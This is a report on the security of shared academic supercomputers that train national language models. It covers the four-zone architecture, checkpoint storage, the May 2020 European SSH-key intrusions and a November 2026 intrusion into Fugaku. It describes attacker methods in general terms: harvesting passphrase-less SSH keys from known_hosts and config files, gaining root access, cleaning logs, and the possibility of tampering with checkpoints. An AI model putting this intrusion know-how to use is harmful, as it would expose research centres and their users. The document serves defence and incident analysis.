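# Security of shared academic supercomputers used to train national language models

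## How a shared supercomputer works and what a training run leaves on it

A shared academic supercomputer is a publicly funded machine on which many research groups, and often companies, hold grants of computing time at once. Examples are LUMI in Finland, MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, JUPITER in Jülich, Alps in Switzerland, and Fugaku and ABCI in Japan. These machines run weather forecasts and physics simulations, and in the last few years governments have also used them to train national models. A national model is a language model that a state supports with money or machines to serve its own languages or reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers.

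A training run produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. Until the team publishes the weights, they are stored on disks that thousands of other people also use and that belong to the centre, the institution that runs the machine. Whether the centre can protect them from copying and tampering depends on how the parts of the machine fit together and who can access each part.

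### The four zones

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual division of a supercomputer into four zones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper as Special Publication 800-223.

- The access zone contains the login nodes, the internet-facing computers on which users arrive, edit files and submit jobs. Machines for moving data in and out stand here too, and often a web portal.
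- The management zone contains the servers from which administrators configure everything else. The scheduler, the program that queues jobs and assigns them computers, also runs here.
- The computing zone is a pool of compute nodes, anywhere from a few to tens of thousands. Many of them carry GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, and a very fast network joins them.
- The data storage zone holds one or more parallel file systems, meaning storage that is spread over many servers and visible from every node.

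NIST offers this as a conceptual guide, and real machines deviate from it. But any large training run passes through all four zones and shares each one with different people.

### From grant to release

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) is the best public account of such a run. It describes, from the engineers' perspective, how researchers from two universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained Apertus, a Swiss model, on Alps. Other teams' runs differ in detail but follow much the same course.

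A training run on a shared supercomputer begins with a grant of computing time. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, won a European Commission competition in 2024 and received, according to LUMI, 2 million GPU hours on that Finnish supercomputer (a GPU hour is one GPU working for one hour). OpenEuroLLM (2025), a consortium that builds open models for the official EU languages, obtained 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI for one year through a Finnish call. Funders publish such awards in some detail. EuroHPC JU, the EU joint undertaking that buys and allocates time on Europe's largest public supercomputers, has a web page, *EuroLingua GPT*, that lists the project's machine, its 2.2 million node hours and the exact dates of its allocation. Anyone can therefore often look up which machine holds an unfinished model, and in which months.

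The researchers then log in, typically from their own laptops, to a login node in the access zone, the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks. Many users share this zone. They can see which commands others issue and which jobs they submit, Guo and colleagues point out, and a network port that one user opens may be open to others as well. The model's own team adds more users, and every account with access to the project's files is a possible way in for an attacker. OpenEuroLLM has 20 partner organisations. One group in it, at the University of Oslo, works on four European machines through the consortium and also on Norway's national machines, according to Sigma2's *Norwegian Language Technology Scales Up with Access to Europe’s Largest Supercomputers* (2025).

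CSCS lets users bring their own software. The Apertus team worked in containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. It started from container images that the chipmaker NVIDIA publishes and added a modified version of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open training framework. Letting users bring their own software suits research that changes from month to month, but it also means that the centre does not choose what runs on its nodes and may have trouble inspecting it. Guo and colleagues warn that containers can hide vulnerable software and that some auditing tools cannot inspect their contents.

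The team downloaded most of its training text from existing archives and converted it into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, which filled about 63 terabytes. The conversion put so much load on the shared storage that other users had less of it for a while. During the same project, someone's large-scale web crawling from inside CSCS set off alarms at outside internet providers because it looked like an attack. If the providers had blacklisted the centre's addresses, unrelated scientific projects would have lost services they needed. Coles and colleagues report that nobody meant any harm in either case and that CSCS has since changed its procedures and monitoring.

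Once the software and data are in place, the researcher submits a script requesting a number of nodes for a length of time, and the job joins the scheduler's queue. The resources available to it depend on demand from other users. On MareNostrum 5, the team behind Spain's models had to switch its largest run between 2,048 and 512 GPUs as demand rose and fell, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). *Apertus 1.5* (2026) records that the successor to Apertus trained for a time only at night and on weekends. Each allocation also has a time limit, so the Apertus team chained its jobs. The scheduler warned each job shortly before its time ran out, the job saved its progress and stopped, and the next one continued from there.

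Ordinary users reach the scheduler only through its commands. Only administrators can log in to the management zone, and they pass through extra controls to do so. Schedulers in this zone run with high privileges and act on behalf of every user, so an intruder who takes one over may gain the same reach. In some configurations, root access (full administrative control) on a single compute node effectively gives root access to the whole machine.

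The training job ran on up to 4,096 GPUs. *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, reports that each node has four GPUs, and a run of this size takes whole nodes. Other users' jobs therefore run on other nodes of the same network during the training job, and on the same nodes before and after it. A finished job can leave data behind in memory and in the GPUs. Guo and colleagues recommend that centres reset GPUs and reboot nodes between jobs, but acknowledge that centres must balance this against keeping the machine busy. They also note that nodes often read and write each other's memory directly, for speed, and that this traffic may bypass the operating system's kernel and its protections.

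Checkpoints accumulate in storage during training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually with the state of the optimizer (the bookkeeping needed to resume training). The Apertus team wrote one every 250 training steps to large shared hard-disk storage, and the Salamandra team wrote one every 2,000 or 5,000 steps. Researchers keep old checkpoints for experiments as well as for restarts. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model trained on ABCI, describes several short side runs that started from intermediate checkpoints of the main run.

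All users share the storage zone. Researchers trained BLOOM, an early multilingual model, on France's Jean Zay machine, and *BLOOM* (2022) describes the file system there as "shared between all nodes and users of the supercomputer". Often only file permissions, and the operating systems that enforce them, keep one project's members from accessing another project's checkpoints. These protections do not stop an administrator or anyone who has obtained an administrator's powers. Encryption with a key that only the user holds would stop them, but the usual encryption of a whole file system does not separate one user from another. A rogue computer that mounts the file system has "complete control of all file system data", according to Guo and colleagues.

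Pre-training of Apertus lasted from March to early August 2025. The team then trained the model to follow instructions. For that stage, CSCS hosted a web application where volunteers labelled examples directly on the stored datasets, which gave still more people some access to the project's data. By the public release in early September, successive versions of the weights had been on shared disks for about half a year.

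### Which models came from which machines

Apertus is typical in having been released publicly. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports using about 1.5 million of Tilde's 2 million hours and putting the weights online. Spain's ALIA-40B has a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, according to OSOR's *Case Study on ALIA* (2026), written for the European Commission's open-source observatory. Japan's Fugaku-LLM can also be used commercially, according to Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024). CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* announced that the model, built by a consortium of universities and companies, is also free to download.

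The main exception is OpenEuroLLM (2025), which announced a grant of over 10 million GPU hours on four machines in December 2025, before the models it was for existed. Three months later, OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) reported that the consortium had released small reference models and planned one with 8 billion parameters (individual weights) by the summer and a larger one later.

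| Model | Machine | Published grant or use | Weights released? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TildeOpen | LUMI | 2 million GPU hours granted | Yes | LUMI |
| OpenEuroLLM | LUMI, Leonardo (Italy), JUPITER, MareNostrum 5 | Over 10 million GPU hours granted | Small reference models only, as of March 2026 | OpenEuroLLM |
| ALIA-40B | MareNostrum 5 | 512 to 2,048 GPUs, for an estimated 215 days | Yes | *Salamandra Technical Report*, OSOR |
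| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5 | No figure | Yes | CentraleSupélec |
| Fugaku-LLM | Fugaku | 13,824 nodes | Yes | Tokyo Tech |
| LLM-jp-4 | ABCI | No figure | Unconfirmed | *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* |
| Apertus | Alps | Over 6 million GPU hours used | Yes | Coles and colleagues |

### Copying, altering, stopping

An intruder can do three kinds of damage to a training run, and the practice of releasing the weights affects each differently.

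Anyone who can read a model's weight files can copy them. The originals stay in place and the training run continues, so the team may never notice. The large version of Apertus occupies about 150 gigabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer in 20 minutes. If the team is going to publish the weights anyway, the loss is modest, because the thief only gets them some months early, plus perhaps a few intermediate versions that nobody planned to share. The loss is serious for a company that trains on the same machine and means to keep its model private. Theft of training data can also be serious, even when the weights are open. Fugaku-LLM's training data, for example, included proprietary Japanese text that the company CyberAgent had collected.

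An attacker needs write access to alter a checkpoint, the training data, a container image or the training code. Releasing the model makes the harm worse, because everyone who downloads it receives the altered version. A tampered checkpoint would also pass its changes on to every side run on the machine that starts from it. OpenEuroLLM has placed its catalogue of training datasets on LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum for all users to read, which saves space and duplicate work. Ordinary users cannot change those files, but someone with root access presumably could, and this would affect every project that trained on the changed copy.

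The standard check against tampering is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. A team can record a dataset's hash once and check the data against it before each use. Checkpoints take more work because the team has to hash each new one as it is written. The team must also store the hashes somewhere an intruder cannot edit them, which rules out the same shared disk. For a national model that will be released anyway, tampering seems a greater danger than theft, though public discussion of model security tends to focus on theft.

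How much work a team loses when a run is stopped depends on what happens to the checkpoints. At the speed Coles and colleagues measured on 4,096 GPUs, 250 steps take about 24 minutes, so a team that saves a checkpoint that often loses less than half an hour of computing in a crash, plus the time to restart. If someone deletes the checkpoints, the team loses everything since the last copy it keeps elsewhere. There may be no such copy, because centres often do not back up users' data by default. Users can also cause a denial of service by accident, since listing a directory with millions of files can jam a parallel file system. Such interruptions are more likely during a long run like Spain's, with an estimated 215 days of computing.

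### Why the centres built them this way

Centres set their machines up this way because they exist to give researchers from many institutions as much computing as the budget can buy, and those researchers need to share data and run their own code. Guo and colleagues observe that users may value security only as far as it does not slow the system down. Centres have mostly put speed first too, spending their money on one machine that is as fast as possible, without a spare. Data-transfer nodes often have no conventional firewall because it would slow the traffic. Malware scanners designed for a single laptop are too slow for petabytes of files, and running them can delay everyone's jobs.

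Even repairs have to be validated for performance and stability before they are installed. During the Apertus run, nodes kept crashing because of a Linux kernel flaw that developers had reported and patched in 2022. Three years later, the newest kernel that CSCS had validated for Alps still contained the flaw, and engineers had to write a workaround into the GPU driver. They treated it as a stability problem, not a security hole, but a security fix to the kernel would presumably be delayed in the same way.

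Coles and colleagues contrast shared academic centres with large commercial operators, whose AI clusters are uniform and serve a single purpose. A company can restrict logins to its own staff, refuse outside software and cut the compute nodes off from the internet without disrupting other groups, such as climate researchers. Its employees may still leak or steal, but it has far fewer people to worry about and one set of rules to enforce. A shared centre has to accommodate groups whose needs conflict. Alps partly separates machine learning from other work by giving it its own software-defined platform, but the boundary is logical, and administrators can move nodes across it by changing labels.

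NIST has begun to include the protection of AI models in its security guidance for supercomputers. In a follow-up to the 2024 guide, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapted 60 general security controls to supercomputers, partly to safeguard AI models. The guidance is American, and centres in Europe and Japan can choose whether to follow it.

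## The May 2020 intrusions into European supercomputing centres

In May 2020 intruders used stolen login credentials to enter academic supercomputers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, and around a dozen centres disconnected their machines from the internet. Governments were not yet training national models on such machines, but two of the affected centres, Jülich and CSCS, now run JUPITER and Alps. The intruders obtained ordinary accounts at many centres and root access at some, which is the access someone would need to steal model weights.

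### Day by day

Dieter Kranzlmüller, director of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich, said in the LRZ interview *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020) that the first observed hacks dated from the beginning of 2020.

The public alarm came on Monday 11 May at the University of Edinburgh, which ran ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer. According to the university's account, quoted in *Supercomputers Across Europe Targeted in Crypto-mining Attack* (Paul, 2020), its technology partners heard that day that someone might have misused user accounts to get in. Staff confirmed that the problem affected a small number of accounts, and they disabled access. By Wednesday the operators were replacing every user's password and SSH key (a pair of files used to log in without a password). *Danger zone! Brit research supercomputer ARCHER's login nodes exploited in cyber-attack*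 (Corfield, 2020) reports that they also told users to change any credentials they also used on other machines.

Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* lists five clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg that also went out of service: Hawk, ForHLR II, bwUniCluster 2.0, BinAC and JUSTUS. Hawk, in Stuttgart, was down within hours of the first attacks on 11 May, according to Duo, a login-security company. Duo gives the same timing for the Taurus machine in Dresden and for LRZ, but LRZ's notice to its users, which LMU's *NOTE* (2020) reproduces, is dated Thursday 14 May. Jülich shut down JURECA, JUWELS and its data gateway JUDAC the same week.

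CSCS also closed on Thursday 14 May. Two days later it announced that it had detected malicious activity and would keep outside access closed until it had restored a safe environment (CSCS, 2020). HZDR, a Helmholtz research centre in Dresden, closed SSH access to four affected systems for a week from noon on Friday 15 May (*Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys*, 2020). Patrick Beuth of *Der Spiegel* counted at least nine attacked supercomputers in Germany, six of them offline, and reported that the attackers had root access in at least one case.

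Some press reports said a machine in Barcelona was also breached, but this remains unconfirmed. Paul lists Spain among the countries with breaches, and somebody in Spain uploaded a sample of the malware to a public scanning service, but that person could have been a researcher. INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports detected cases in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom and does not mention Spain.

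The closures did much of the damage. LRZ's computers went on running jobs, but users could not fetch the results. RWTH Aachen's *CLAIX-2018 contributes to the Sars-CoV-2 research* describes how centres isolated their machines so quickly that nobody could back up current data first, which delayed work on Covid-19. CSCS stayed closed for thirteen days, though it kept the Swiss weather service's forecasts running. A team training a model there could not have accessed its checkpoints or checked whether anyone had changed them during that time.

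### How a stolen key opens the next centre

Researchers use SSH to open a command line on a remote machine. A user creates a key pair, copies the public key to every machine they want to reach, and keeps the private key. Anyone who has the private key can log in as that user. The program that creates the keys prompts for a passphrase to encrypt the private key, but users can leave it blank, which is convenient for people who copy data and submit jobs all day.

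Researchers also tend to have accounts in many places. James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, describes in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026) how British users start on a university machine, work up to regional and national ones, and collect accounts on as many as they can. Many users leave private keys on the supercomputers so they can move between them. An intruder who enters a centre through one person's account can take any private key that person has left there. With root access, the intruder can take everyone's keys and immediately use those without passphrases.

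An intruder who has an SSH key still has to know which machines accept it. Two SSH files, which Davenport calls "the answer to a villain's prayer", provide this information. The known_hosts file lists the machines a user has connected to, so that SSH can recognise them next time. The config file often records the user name and key for each machine.

*Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*, a mid-2000s study by Schechter, Jung and colleagues, had already measured this weakness using data from 2,477 user accounts across 173 computers. The researchers found 447 private key files, of which 276 (61.7%) were unencrypted. On half of the computers where they could examine every account, the known_hosts files listed fourteen or more machines on distant networks. Five percent of users had entries for over 75% of all the destinations.

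The developers of OpenSSH, the most common version of the program, responded in March 2005 with an option to store the machine names as hashes, but the old technique evidently still worked fifteen years later. An intruder can still test guesses against a hashed list, and hashing known_hosts does not hide the addresses in config.

LRZ reached much the same diagnosis in a statement of 21 May 2020, quoted by Duo. The attack had required both compromised accounts on outside systems whose private keys had empty passphrases and a software error that gave administrator rights after a normal login. LRZ controlled neither the outside systems nor the passphrases. Davenport points out that an administrator holds only the public key and cannot find out whether the user has protected the private key, or even which computer it is on.

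Teams that train national models, such as the University of Oslo group in OpenEuroLLM, also work on many machines, and their keys are only as safe as the least secure place they store them.

### Forty hours at Bath

Davenport's timeline of events at the University of Bath is the most detailed public account of how a site responded. The university ran Balena, a machine with 3,000 processor cores and 400 users, half of them students, and had no incident plan for it. Balena's manager was on paternity leave, no IT staff were on campus because of the pandemic, and the first online examinations were to begin a week later.

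At 11.23 p.m. on Monday 11 May the manager, though on leave, forwarded the system administrator an email with the subject line "Issues with ARCHER and (potentially) Cirrus", another Edinburgh machine. Davenport thinks the subject line was too weak. Three members of staff did not open a chat channel until 1.36 p.m. on Tuesday, and they asked Davenport to take command. By 4.16 p.m. the IT security manager had identified an account with onward access to Balena and notified the incident response team for British higher education. Just after 6 p.m. the administrator, who saw no sign that anyone had root access, proposed blocking outgoing connections, and Davenport agreed within three minutes.

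On Wednesday at 2.40 p.m. the administrator concluded that intruders had compromised Balena after all. Its users learned that it was offline at 3.27 p.m., forty hours after the first email.

ARCHER's own warning had come through Cray, the company that built it. Jülich alerted Cray's German office, which told the British office, which told Edinburgh. This fits the university's statement that its technology partners heard first. It also means that Jülich knew something was wrong by 11 May at the latest, and that the news did not pass directly from one public centre to the other.

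Communication within Britain was not much better. Staff at the regional supercomputers shared information with each other, but Davenport judged that universities with no link to that group were much worse off than Bath. At Bath, a mail filter marked emails about the incident as spam. The university's head of research heard about the incident as a rumour eight days after it began, and its chief executive was "pretty angry".

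The team also had to decide whose credentials to cancel. Late on Wednesday, staff of Isambard, a regional machine, suggested that Bath disable all SSH keys, because the attack had probably spread through them. Davenport noted that this would cause users a lot of trouble. Bath used one password per person for nearly everything, from laptops to examinations, so an intruder who had recorded passwords on Balena could have used them to get into other university systems. The team had no evidence that anyone had recorded passwords but could not rule it out, so it made people who had been active on Balena between 3 and 15 May change theirs. Davenport decided against resetting the passwords of all 25,000 users just before the examinations.

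Meanwhile the administrator tried to rebuild Balena on a newer version of its operating system but had trouble with the file system. The company that had assembled the machine no longer existed. When the team met on 20 May, nobody could tell them how the intruders had gained root access, so they could not be sure the newer version would fix the vulnerability. They patched the old version instead and reopened Balena on 22 May.

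This risk was defensible for Bath because the university had banned sensitive data from the machine. It would be much harder to defend at a centre that stores a company's private model.

### Which flaw, and for what purpose

How the intruders went from ordinary accounts to root access is still in dispute. Chris Doman, co-founder of the British firm Cado Security, attributed it to the Linux kernel flaw CVE-2019-15666, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. Cado published little evidence for this. Its *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) mentions the flaw only in a comment copied from the discussion site Slashdot. The anonymous commenter, who claimed to work in British supercomputing, wrote that the intruders were "possibly" using it. Doman may have had other evidence that he did not publish.

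Davenport thinks the flaw was probably a zero-day, meaning that the software's developers did not yet know of it and so had not patched it, but he gives no technical proof either. The 2019 flaw had been named in public by 16 May and would have been an obvious thing to test for, yet four days later Bath still regarded the exploit as unknown, which supports his view. However, Bath updated Balena only about once a year, so an old flaw might well have worked there. Past experience also favours an old flaw, since *Our Current Threat Environment* (Nixon, 2013) found that intruders in research computing almost always gained root access through known holes with patches available. Leif Nixon had by then handled such intrusions for about a decade, starting at Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre in Linköping.

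If a patch for the flaw already existed, installing it promptly would have confined the intruders to the accounts whose keys they had stolen. If the flaw was new, patching would not have helped, and a centre has to plan for intruders with root access on its login nodes. The intruders may also have used different flaws at different sites.

The motive is just as uncertain. On 15 May, the security team of EGI, a body that coordinates shared research computing across Europe, published an analysis blaming a group that wanted processor time to mine cryptocurrency. The analysis, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". Some of the hijacked machines mined Monero and others relayed traffic, and at one site the mining ran only at night, The Cyber Post reported.

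EGI analysed two incidents but found evidence of mining in only one, where the hijacked machines were in contact with a server that coordinates mining. The other involved two small programs, one that lets an intruder regain root access on demand and one that deletes traces from the logs. The same programs turned up in Britain and at LRZ. Intruders in both incidents logged in from the same hijacked computer at a university in Kraków. Cado also found that the mining server shared a security certificate with a machine on a Chinese research network from which intruders had logged in. One group may well have been behind all the intrusions, but the evidence for mining at ARCHER or LRZ is indirect.

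The victims did not accept the mining explanation. Edinburgh told reporters that accounts of mining on ARCHER "are incorrect", according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Kranzlmüller called mining an unproven hypothesis and added that LRZ would have noticed a sudden rise in power consumption. Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage. That is possible, but attackers who wanted investigators to find a decoy would have had little reason to run it only at night. Theft of computing time seems a better explanation for the sites where investigators found mining software. The intrusions at the other sites have no good explanation yet.

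### Culprits and stolen data

No one has publicly established who was responsible. The logins came through networks in Kraków and China, but EGI had described all of these networks as compromised, so the addresses don't show where the intruders were based. Some people blamed China, especially as the FBI had warned that same week of Chinese hackers seeking Covid-19 research, but Kranzlmüller said there was no evidence of Chinese involvement. Cado thought that, if EGI was right about the mining, the intruders were more likely to be criminals after money than spies. Bavarian police and prosecutors opened an investigation, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assisted ARCHER, but Davenport wrote in June 2026 that people without access to classified information still did not know what the hack had been.

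Kranzlmüller also doubted that Covid-19 research was the target, partly because scientists publish such results anyway. Planned publication reduces the motive to steal research but not to tamper with it, and the same applies to national models meant for release.

The centres made similar but not identical statements about data theft. Edinburgh found no evidence of any effect on research, client or personal data. LRZ had so far found no sign that anyone had read or manipulated users' files. Bath had evidence that the intruders had done preparatory work, but none showing whether they had taken anything.

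Bath's wording is the most careful, and probably the right one for all of them. The intruders had a tool for cleaning logs, and even without it, someone with root access can read a file and leave little trace. Kranzlmüller was confident that LRZ would notice if large amounts of data left at once without prior arrangement. That might have caught the theft of an entire archive, but the weights of a model like Apertus would be a modest transfer on a machine whose users work with terabytes of data.

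### Earlier and later intrusions

An intruder known as Stakkato had already used this method between 2003 and 2005, entering more than 1,000 sites in 18 months, including supercomputing centres, universities and military systems, and stealing source code from the network company Cisco. Schechter and colleagues report that one victim's logs showed connections to the machines listed in a known_hosts file immediately after the intruder had read it. Stakkato was a 16-year-old in Uppsala. According to Nixon, a court convicted him of six intrusions, gave him a suspended sentence and ordered him to pay damages of a few tens of thousands of euros. American prosecutors later indicted him too, and Sweden took over that case in 2010 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Kingdom of Sweden Accepts Request for Transfer of Prosecution*, 2010).

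Linköping's experience in that period shows that changing everyone's credentials does little good if users type or store the new ones on a computer the intruder still controls. In June 2004 the centre disabled every account and sent users new passwords on paper (Nixon 2004, *Security breach*). The intruder had stolen the old ones from people who logged in from compromised computers at Chalmers, another Swedish university. NSC then told the same users, in *Yet another intrusion*, that someone had got back in with a brand new password that had also been stolen.

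In 2011, intruders replaced the SSH programs on the University of Oslo's Titan cluster with versions that recorded passwords. Nixon traced the probable entry point to the account of a user at a European astrophysics facility whose network was full of compromised machines. In 2013 he estimated that stolen or weak SSH credentials caused 90% of incidents in research computing, and he named "a sixteen-year-old kid using tactics from the previous decade" as the main threat.

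In 2021 the Slovak security company ESET described Kobalos, a small and unusually sophisticated backdoor that it had found on supercomputers, working with the security team at the physics laboratory CERN. Kobalos gives its operators a command line and access to the file system. On most infected machines, they also replaced the SSH client with one that captures credentials, which they could then use to get into other machines. In its announcement, ESET did not link Kobalos to the intruders of May 2020.

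The Kobalos malware did not mine cryptocurrency. According to Data Center Dynamics, ESET could not determine what the attackers wanted, but the attackers could read and write any file on an infected machine. For unreleased weights, this is more worrying than the May 2020 intrusions. Mining takes a lot of electricity and processor time, which supercomputing centres monitor, but copying a checkpoint or changing a few numbers in it takes very little of either.

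### What centres changed

Nearly every affected centre began by cancelling credentials, and some unaffected ones did too. Belgium's Flemish centres had found nothing abnormal, but VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) announced that they would delete every SSH key uploaded before that date. The centres also limited direct connections to university networks and most Belgian internet providers. Users on other networks had to register their IP address or connect through their university.

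| Centre or machine | Closed | Reopened | Login on return | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | 21–22 May | New key with a passphrase, plus a new password | Duo, Paul |
| Balena, Bath | 13 May | 22 May | New password for recent users | Davenport |
| CSCS, Switzerland | 14 May | 27 May | No details given | CSCS |
| LRZ, near Munich | 14 May | Planned for early June, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. only | New password and new key | LRZ |
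| Two clusters in Karlsruhe | Mid-May | Mid-June | No SSH keys at first | KIT (2020) |

LRZ limited access to daytime hours so that its staff could watch the logins more closely. Göttingen, which had found no intruders, switched off passwords on 15 May and allowed only keys, preferably with a passphrase, according to GWDG's *Information* (2020). Karlsruhe, by contrast, reopened without keys. Both methods are vulnerable, because a program on a compromised machine can record passwords and keys may be stored unencrypted on a user's disk.

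American centres already widely used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. British staff discussed it at a meeting on 26 May, and HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record the question of whether it was overkill and might hinder research. The difficulty was that many groups run programs that log in automatically to submit jobs and move data, and a program cannot easily read a code from a phone. The argument in favour was that many researchers have accounts on several machines, and a second factor would stop an attacker from moving from one machine to another.

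By August, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) had introduced one-time codes for all its supercomputers and again allowed users to log in with SSH keys, provided they registered them in a central system. For ordinary work, users had to enter a code as well as use their key, but at most once an hour. For automated work, they could register a key that needed no code, but operators had to approve it first and it could run only a single command. A thief could still use a stolen key of this kind, but only to run that command.

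A second authentication factor would have stopped most of the jumps from centre to centre in May 2020. It does less against an intruder who already controls a login node, who can take over a session after the user has entered the code. Schechter and colleagues had described this method years before. A second factor also doesn't fix the vulnerability that leads to root access, so the University of Bath changed how it patches as well. The system that replaced its Balena cluster has two alternating sets of login machines, so staff can update one while users work on the other.

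## The November 2026 intrusion into Japan's Fugaku

In November 2026, intruders broke into the internal network from which operators run Fugaku, Japan's fastest supercomputer. They got in through a public web page and then collected hundreds of SSH keys to other machines. The intruders who broke into European machines in May 2020 had instead used stolen SSH keys to enter through the login nodes. RIKEN, the government-backed research institute that operates Fugaku in Kobe, shut it down on 14 November, and it was still off on 5 December.

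RIKEN published reports on 16 and 20 November. On 3 December it gave a third account to the education ministry's committee for HPCI, Japan's network of shared research supercomputers centred on Fugaku. In that account, RIKEN corrected its 16 November report on how the intruders had got in.

### Through the status page

Fugaku had a public dashboard that showed its operating status in real time. Between 10 and 13 November, intruders used this dashboard to get into the operations network, where they manipulated several servers, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026). RIKEN found that the intruders had planted unauthorised programs on some of those servers.

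An outside company that maintains these systems for RIKEN detected suspicious traffic on Thursday 12 November, according to Jiji Press's *User Info of Fugaku Supercomputer May Have Been Leaked* (2026). The times below are in Japanese time and come from Nihon Jiji Shimbun's account of RIKEN's first report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 November | Earliest date RIKEN gives for the intrusion |
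| Thursday 12 November | RIKEN and its contractor detect suspicious traffic and begin to investigate |
| Friday 13 November, 16:33 | RIKEN confirms the intrusion |
| Friday, 20:59 | RIKEN reports to the education ministry |
| Friday, 22:07 | RIKEN isolates the system the intruders had used to get in |
| Saturday 14 November, 04:30 | RIKEN stops Fugaku's operation and cuts off outside access |
| Saturday, 20:20 | RIKEN replaces the management keys |
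| Sunday 15 November, 10:51 | RIKEN informs the other HPCI institutions |
| Sunday, 16:18 | RIKEN emails users, stops all jobs and disables every user's login key |
| Monday 16 November, 17:55 | RIKEN reports to Japan's data protection authority |

RIKEN isolated the system the intruders had come through five and a half hours after confirming the intrusion, and closed Fugaku to outside access after twelve hours. RIKEN may not have understood the intruders' whole route at first. Yoshihiro Seki, the education minister, told reporters on 17 November that RIKEN had identified the web page as the entry point only on the 15th, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026).

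Seki also disclosed that RIKEN had learned on 14 November that someone had taken a key giving administrator access to the servers that make up Fugaku. This is probably the most serious fact of the case. RIKEN replaced its management keys that evening, sixteen hours after it had cut off outside access. It is not publicly known when the intruders obtained the key or whether they used it. If they got it early, they could have had administrator access for more than three days.

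Users' jobs apparently kept running until Sunday afternoon, a day and a half after the shutdown began. A training run in progress that weekend would have continued writing checkpoints to a machine while someone else had its administrator key.

RIKEN told the ministry about the intrusion within four and a half hours but told the other HPCI institutions only after 42 hours and its users after almost 48. The delay mattered because the intruders had collected keys to outside machines, and the keys' owners and the machines' operators could not cancel the keys until they knew about the theft. RIKEN may not have known about the keys on Friday evening. Qian Zheng (2026) reported in Xinhua's *日研究所承认“富岳”超算遭非法访问* that by Sunday, recipients of RIKEN's email were posting about it on X, and RIKEN confirmed to reporters that the email was genuine. RIKEN released its first public report on Monday.

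### Names, addresses and 430 keys

The first report said that the intruders might have taken the names, email addresses and user IDs of up to 4,222 Fugaku users. Within four days, RIKEN had searched its logs again, partly with AI tools, and found traces of access to much more of these users' registration data, including home addresses, employers, phone numbers and the type of identity document each person had used. It found no evidence that copies of the documents had leaked. Users also register their nationality, according to RIKEN's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」利用者及び HPCI-ID 保有者の個人に関するデータの取扱について* (2020), but RIKEN has not said whether the intruders saw it.

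The same authentication system held the names and email addresses of up to 375 users of a second machine, Rikyu. RIKEN intends this new supercomputer, which has 1,600 NVIDIA GPUs, for developing and training large AI models for science, among other work (RIKEN, 2026). It entered full operation on 14 October, less than a month before the intrusion.

RIKEN has reported no other loss for Rikyu, although Jiji Press wrote that research data belonging to users of both machines might have leaked. RIKEN did not say in its first report whether it had also shut down Rikyu. These gaps matter because Rikyu is more likely than Fugaku to hold unreleased model weights.

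The intruders also went through users' home directories, where each account keeps its personal files. RIKEN found traces showing that they had collected and moved 430 private keys for logging in to other institutions' supercomputers and cloud services. Of these, 233 had no passphrase, so a thief could use them immediately on any machine that accepts them and does not require a second factor. The other 197 each had a passphrase, which makes them safer, but a thief could try to guess it on their own computer, where no administrator would see the attempts.

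Of the collected keys, 54% had no passphrase, compared with the 62% that Schechter and colleagues found in the mid-2000s. The two samples are not strictly comparable, since RIKEN counted only the keys the intruders had gathered. Still, twenty years of advice and the European intrusions of 2020 seem to have changed researchers' habits very little.

The intruders tried some of the keys on outside systems, but it is unclear whether they connected to any. Kobe Shimbun's *スパコン「富岳」不正アクセスで認証情報430件流出 理研が調査委員会を設置へ* (2026) reported traces of connections, based on RIKEN's second report, while the account of 3 December refers only to attempts. RIKEN has not named the systems and says it has confirmed no other misuse.

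RIKEN disabled its users' keys for Fugaku, but it could not cancel their keys to machines elsewhere. Only the institution running the machine, or the user through an account there, can do that. RIKEN therefore had to contact the keys' owners one by one and ask them to cancel the keys.

No one has publicly identified the intruders. RIKEN briefed police in Hyogo, where Fugaku is located, and in Saitama, where it has its headquarters.

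### What RIKEN says about research data

RIKEN has said that the intrusion may have affected research data files that users had stored on Fugaku, but that it has so far confirmed no specific facts showing that research results leaked. It said both in the first report, added nothing on the subject in the second, and repeated both on 3 December, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026).

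RIKEN has said only that it has not found proof of a leak so far. It has not claimed that the files are safe, or that it has checked every file and found no copying. Investigators might lack proof because no leak occurred or because the intruders left no record of one.

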